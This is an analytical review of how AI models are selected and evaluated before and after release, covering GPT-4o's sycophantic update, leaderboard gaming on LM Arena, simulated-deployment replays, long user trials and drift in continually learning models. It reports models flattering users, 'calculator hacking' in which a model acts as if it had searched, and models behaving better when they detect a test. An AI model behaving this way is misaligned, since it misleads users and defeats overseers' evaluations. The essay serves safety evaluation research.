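People or organisations have made the selection in every real case so far. OpenAI picked HH, Chai picked its reward model, hospitals picked Epic's software and the Pentagon rejected Anthropic. This supports Boudry and Friederich's claim that AI systems are domesticated. It is weaker evidence that domestication will keep out harmful traits, because the selectors often relied on measures that did not detect the harm, as OpenAI did when it chose HH.

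Open-weight models do not fit neatly into either scenario, because setting the criteria and controlling the copying are separate powers.

| | Who sets the criteria | Who could stop the copying |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | OpenAI, under pressure from users | OpenAI |
| Open-weight models | Many developers, intermediaries and users | Nobody, once enough people have copies |
| Self-replicating agents in the wild (hypothetical) | Nobody | Perhaps whoever controls the computers they run on |

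OpenAI could withdraw HH from every ChatGPT user within days. If HH had been an open-weight model, OpenAI could have published a less flattering version and asked people to switch, but it could not have deleted the copies people had already downloaded or corrected the models other developers had made from them.

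## What assessment before release foresees and what it misses

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so its developer has to find the important faults before release. A company that can withdraw its model also gains from finding faults early, because a model can become much harder to withdraw once users are attached to it, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. In the cases so far, assessment before release failed in four ways that call for different remedies.

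| What went wrong | Example | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested for the trait | OpenAI had no sycophancy test for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o | A test for that trait |
| A favourable measure outweighed a warning | OpenAI put A/B results ahead of testers' doubts about the same update | A rule, fixed in advance, about which findings block a release |
| The pressure began only after release | ChatGPT carried no advertising when OpenAI chose its 2025 models | Tests under the prices, permissions and customers likely to come |
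| The test became a target | Meta entered a model customised to please voters on a public leaderboard | New tests that developers cannot pick among or train for |

Managers released the GPT-4o update without a test for sycophancy, and they overruled a warning from their testers. A sycophancy score alone might not have stopped the release, because they could have overruled that too.

### When developers optimise for the test

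The leaderboard in Meta's case was LM Arena, then also known as Chatbot Arena, which uses a Bradley–Terry model to calculate scores from contests between pairs of anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They found that developers could test several unreleased variants privately and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants before it launched Llama 4.

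Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. Suppose all 27 have the same true score θ, and each measured score is θ + sZ, where s is the standard error and Z is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. A single variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is

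1 − 0.9772²⁷ ≈ 0.46.

The average of the highest draw is

E[max Z] = ∫ x · 27φ(x)Φ(x)²⁶ dx ≈ 2.0,

where φ and Φ are the normal density and cumulative distribution. The developer can therefore expect to publish a score about two standard errors too high.

Singh and colleagues entered one Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the highest of 27 such scores would be about 22 points too high.

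LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answers that chance could explain the difference between the two scores. That is true, but a developer who can choose between them will keep the higher one. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes arrive. It also objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place but only about 50 from twenty in another, so LMArena's smaller figure is safer to rely on.

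New votes remove only the part of the winner's lead that came from luck. If the variants differ, the winner is the one voters like best, and it will keep that advantage however many people vote. LMArena considers this a benefit because private testing helps developers find their best models, but the experiments on flattery suggest that people don't always prefer the better answer. Willison (2025) quotes the arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The arena then added the version that people could download.

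Training on the arena's data has a similar effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a test resembling the arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena points out that a model, rather than people, judges the responses in that test.

The arena has since changed its rules. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer offering early access had to confirm in writing that the model was the one it would release. These rules deal with scores that are high by luck and with developers releasing a different model from the one tested. But a later version of that document, *Live and Community-Driven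 AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several variants privately. Singh and colleagues had asked the arena to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score.

### Predicting what users will reward

Most safety tests measure how often a model does something harmful. To foresee selection pressure, a developer also needs to know whether users will reward that behavior. The developer can test this by writing pairs of answers to the same message, one harmful and one not, and scoring both with a model of user approval. If the harmful answers tend to score higher, a company that trains on approval will push its product towards harmful answers.

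Meta's predictor of heart reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with real hearts across ten versions, so a model can forecast approval well. There is much less evidence that it can forecast harm. Meta's researchers knew that their predictor undervalued some proper refusals, and safety violations did rise slightly after they trained on it, but they had not estimated the size of the increase. The method also covers only pressure from users' reactions, so it could not have predicted that hospitals would keep a sepsis model because it was free.

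### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has checked a different method against what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and another model grades it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the model will misbehave after release.

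In 13 comparable cases, the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7.

The replay was worse at predicting rates. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than assuming no change for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and no more accurate on average. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. They mostly blame differences between the replay software and the real product, and calculate that without these their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

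Replayed conversations are also hard to distinguish from real ones, which matters because a model that detects a test may behave better during it. A detector classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of standard evaluations. Outside researchers can use public chat logs instead of OpenAI's own data, but the typical error is then about 2.4-fold rather than 1.75-fold.

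The replay covers only the next reply, so it cannot show how the conversation would have continued or whether the user would have come back the next day. Like other tests of limited size, it is also likely to miss rare failures. But a developer could score the replayed replies with a model of user approval to estimate both how common a trait is and whether users would reward it.

### Long conversations and simulated users

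Assessment before release can underestimate harm if it tests only short conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed the conversations of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Most of its tests gave a model up to 20 messages. With 350 earlier messages added, the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

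Old transcripts can also make a new model look safer than it is. Moore and colleagues selected conversations that contained harmful replies, most of them written by GPT-4o. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, the rate of delusion-related behaviour fell from 86% to 50%. Much of that fall comes from selecting conversations for their harmful replies, because a second reply to the same message will often be less harmful, even from the same model. A developer should therefore compare a new model with a fresh run of the old one.

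Replaying a whole conversation with a new model is awkward because the user's recorded messages stop fitting the model's replies. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) explains that a "yes" makes no sense if the new model asked a different question. Researchers can have another model play the user instead. *AI Psychosis* (2026), for example, describes simulated users that were based on people's Reddit posts because no real chatbot conversations by those people were available.

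*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested how well simulated users stand in for real ones. GPT-4o played the users, working from profiles of real people, and the study compared the ratings that assistants earned with simulated and real users. The rank correlation between the two was 0.77 for maths tutoring and 0.70 for writing documents. Without the detailed profiles, it was 0.61 and 0.55. The profiles were drawn from the real conversations, which a developer would not have for a new product.

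*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reported less encouraging results. Tests with simulated users understated agents' performance on hard shopping tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulation was least reliable for speakers of African American and Indian English. Dou and colleagues' conversations averaged about seven turns, so their correlations don't show how well a simulated user would behave after 350 messages.

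### Trials that last for weeks

Real people can use a product for long enough to change their habits. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The trial randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic.

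People spent the most time with the engaging voice, about 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, so a company selecting for time spent would have kept it. But for a given amount of use, people with either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those with text. The version people used most was therefore not the most harmful on average, although the advantage of voice faded among heavier users.

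Loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time spent with other people. Fang and colleagues did not include a group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. They also warn that four weeks may be too short. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* finds that emotional use is common only in a small group of users, so an average could hide their problems.

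The trial offers no evidence that it can predict outcomes, because nobody used it to make a forecast and then checked whether the forecast was right. It came out a month before the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, but it could not have predicted the sycophancy because all its participants used the same underlying model.

A British trial better shows what several weeks can add. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. They had 2,028 adults each talk to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. But people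 became sadder over the month when conversations ended, and their sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions.

A one-day test would have overestimated how long people keep enjoying a warm chatbot and underestimated how attached they become. A company that chooses versions by user ratings might eventually drop the warm one, while a company that chooses by return visits might keep it.

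Even a month-long trial may not predict what happens in a year. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) contacted 114 people a year after a five-week experiment in which some of them had to use AI for emotional conversations. The assignment had left no detectable effect. People's own reasons for using AI at the end of the experiment were more informative. Those who had used it at all for company scored about half a point higher a year later on a five-point scale of problematic use, and so did those who had used it to escape their problems. The sample was small and only seven people scored above the midpoint of the scale, but a developer could easily add a question about people's reasons for using AI to a trial.

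Long studies also lose participants. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), 1,182 users of Character.AI answered a first survey, and only 37% of them answered again about a year later. A year-long trial of one version would probably still be running when that version was replaced, since Williams and colleagues' data cover four OpenAI releases in about eight months.

Kirk and colleagues' design partly avoids this problem because it tests a trait at several strengths. They also rated 100 existing models for the same trait, on a scale from −1 to +1. The typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28. A developer could place a new model on that scale in an afternoon and look up how a month with a similarly warm model had affected people, without running another trial.

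### Permissions and prices

Developers usually test a product with its launch settings, but many users of coding agents later remove the permission checks, and companies add advertising or cut computing costs. A developer could list the settings users can choose and test the least restrictive ones, then repeat the tests with the shorter thinking time or cheaper model that a tight budget would require. It could also ask which of its candidate models it would choose if it earned money from each visit by a free user.

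Testing an agent with loose permissions on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. At first, a model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, or about chance, when the imitator could consult the original session, the code and records of earlier tool use. Realistic tests of this kind are therefore possible. But they did not vary permissions or prices, so their accuracy figures do not show whether anyone can predict which settings will prevail.

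### A tutoring chatbot sold on weekly use

Suppose a company sells a maths tutoring chatbot to school districts and advertises the share of pupils who use it every week. Districts decide whether to renew, teachers whether to set homework on it, pupils whether to return to it, and the company which versions to keep. They can all learn about weekly use within days. Exam results arrive months later and depend on many things besides the chatbot.

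| Likely variant | Why it could spread | Linked harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the full answer when a pupil is stuck | Homework takes less time, so pupils return | They learn less |
| Praises almost every attempt | Pupils rate it highly | They don't find their mistakes |
| Sends reminders and counts daily streaks | Weekly use goes up | Pupils log in without needing help |
| Uses a smaller, cheaper model | Each school costs less to serve | Wrong explanations that pupils cannot detect |

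The company could use simulated pupils to measure cheaply how often each version gives away the answer. This would not measure how much real pupils learn, since the correlation of 0.77 that Dou and colleagues reported was for ratings of the tutor. To measure learning, the company needs to run a trial that randomly assigns some classes to use the chatbot and others to do their usual homework. After eight weeks, all the pupils would take a test without the chatbot, on questions the company has never seen.

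The company and the district could agree in advance to stop expansion if the chatbot classes score more than 0.1 standard deviations below the others. With 25 pupils in a class and a correlation of 0.1 between classmates' scores, the trial needs about 109 classes in each group to get a standard error of 0.05. A chatbot that makes no difference would then fail about 2.5% of the time. One that lowers scores by 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 42nd, would have about a 2.5% chance of passing. Testing pupils at the start as well would reduce the number of classes needed.

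The company will change the chatbot between trials, so it also needs a faster check, such as how often the chatbot gives a full answer before the pupil has tried the problem. If that rate rises to 1.5 times its level in the last trial, the company goes back to the version it tested. Somebody outside the sales team should have the power to enforce both rules. Otherwise, a month of high weekly use could outweigh a bad result, as the A/B test did at OpenAI.

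### Systems that change after the test

Some systems could change without any decision by the company. Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that checks whether an AI system, together with the software around it, has five properties:

1. It can copy itself or start new instances.
2. Its prompts, memories, tools, code or policies persist from one instance to the next.
3. Something produces variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging models.
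4. Rewards, benchmarks, engagement, market performance or the need to avoid removal favour some variants.
5. It has access to an environment such as a browser, cloud computing or an institution's workflow.

The first four resemble Lewontin's conditions, and the fifth concerns how far the system could act. Rana and Singh propose that developers keep lineage records of prompts, memories, reward models and settings, similar to the family trees on Hugging Face but more detailed. They also propose making release depend on fixed conditions. For example, a system could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself unsupervised, and the developer would have to be able to revoke every variant and pass shutdown tests set in advance.

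Rana and Singh offer no data. They call for measurable thresholds, but most of their conditions are yes-or-no requirements. The assessment would help most with agents that copy themselves. The tutoring chatbot has persistence, variation and selection, but people do all its copying, so it could meet every condition and still teach children less each term.

Testing is also less informative if a model keeps learning after release. Current assessments mostly examine a frozen model, whose parameters stay the same until the next update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns continuously from its users. People who push back against a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually learns to give in. After six months it may help with requests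 it refused in the tests, although nobody attacked it or decided to change it.

The article suggests limits on how far a model may drift before someone retests it, along with logs of what it has learned. Drift has to be measured from the model that the evaluators tested, not from last week's version. If each weekly update makes a model 1% less likely to refuse a dangerous request, no single update looks alarming, but after 26 weeks the model refuses about 23% fewer of them. The article also notes that continual learning had not reached leading models at scale by January 2026. But products with frozen models change too, since a company can alter the instructions, the memory feature or the default settings at any time.

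### Monitoring medical devices

In addition to testing before sale, the European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to collect data on a device's safety and performance for as long as it is in use. They generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone has died and two if there is a serious threat to public health. They must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents, which could reveal a gradual decline in safety or performance that no single case would.

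Makers of all but the lowest-risk devices also write regular safety reports, which include sales figures and an estimate of who uses the device. These reports are useful for studying selection because they put evidence of harm beside evidence of spread. A regulator could notice, for example, that the version with more incidents is also the one gaining customers.

In the United States, device manufacturers have 30 days to tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, or five working days if they must act urgently to prevent substantial harm. Hospitals must also report device-related deaths and serious injuries. For some devices, the FDA can order the manufacturer to run a study after approval. A manufacturer that expects to update its AI can submit a plan in advance that describes the changes and how it will test them. It can then make those changes without applying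 again, but a significant change outside the plan needs a new review. Such a plan resembles the drift limit proposed for models that keep learning.

These duties depend on somebody connecting the harm with the device, which is unlikely when sepsis software misses a patient. They also apply only to products that count as medical devices. Epic's sepsis model spread without FDA review, and most tutoring and companion chatbots are not covered at all. *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution* (Skumanich and Kim, 2026) proposes a framework in which institutions watch for patterns across many uses of an AI system, such as the same text structures turning up in unrelated tasks. Skumanich and Kim have not yet tested whether it gives useful warnings.

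### Should an uncertain forecast block a release?

A developer could reasonably object that forecasts of social effects are too unreliable to justify keeping a useful product from people. The best-tested method was once wrong by a factor of 21, and a month-long trial could not separate the effects of a chatbot from those of the season. Even a fairly good forecast would cause many false alarms. Suppose one release in ten does serious social harm, and forecasters flag 80% of the harmful releases and 20% of the harmless ones. If every flagged release were blocked, 8 harmful and 18 harmless releases out of every 100 would be stopped, so more than two thirds of the blocked products would have been harmless.

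Staged release lets a developer avoid an all-or-nothing decision by giving the product to a small share of users first and expanding only if agreed measures stay within limits. The developer can then use an uncertain forecast to decide how small the first stage should be and what to measure during it. Anthropic, for example, introduced auto mode in Claude Code in steps, taking about five months to go from preview to default.

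Staged release works well for detecting harms that are common, quick and visible, but detecting rare harms requires stages with very many users. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new version raised that to 0.08%, a stage with 50,000 users would have about 40 cases instead of 35, and chance alone moves such a count by about six. To detect the increase reliably, OpenAI would have to compare two random groups of about 1.2 million users each. It has enough users for that, but most companies don't.

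Releasing a system to a small group first also does not help if the developer measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o showed. Users can also grow attached to the system during the weeks in which the developer waits for evidence, so by the time a slow-developing harm becomes clear, the earliest users may be the ones who most want to keep the product.

The developer of an open-weight model can release it in stages only while keeping it on its own servers. It could offer access that way for some months and watch what happens, but people will fine-tune the model and remove its safeguards only after they can download it, so the developer has to forecast the effects of releasing the weights.
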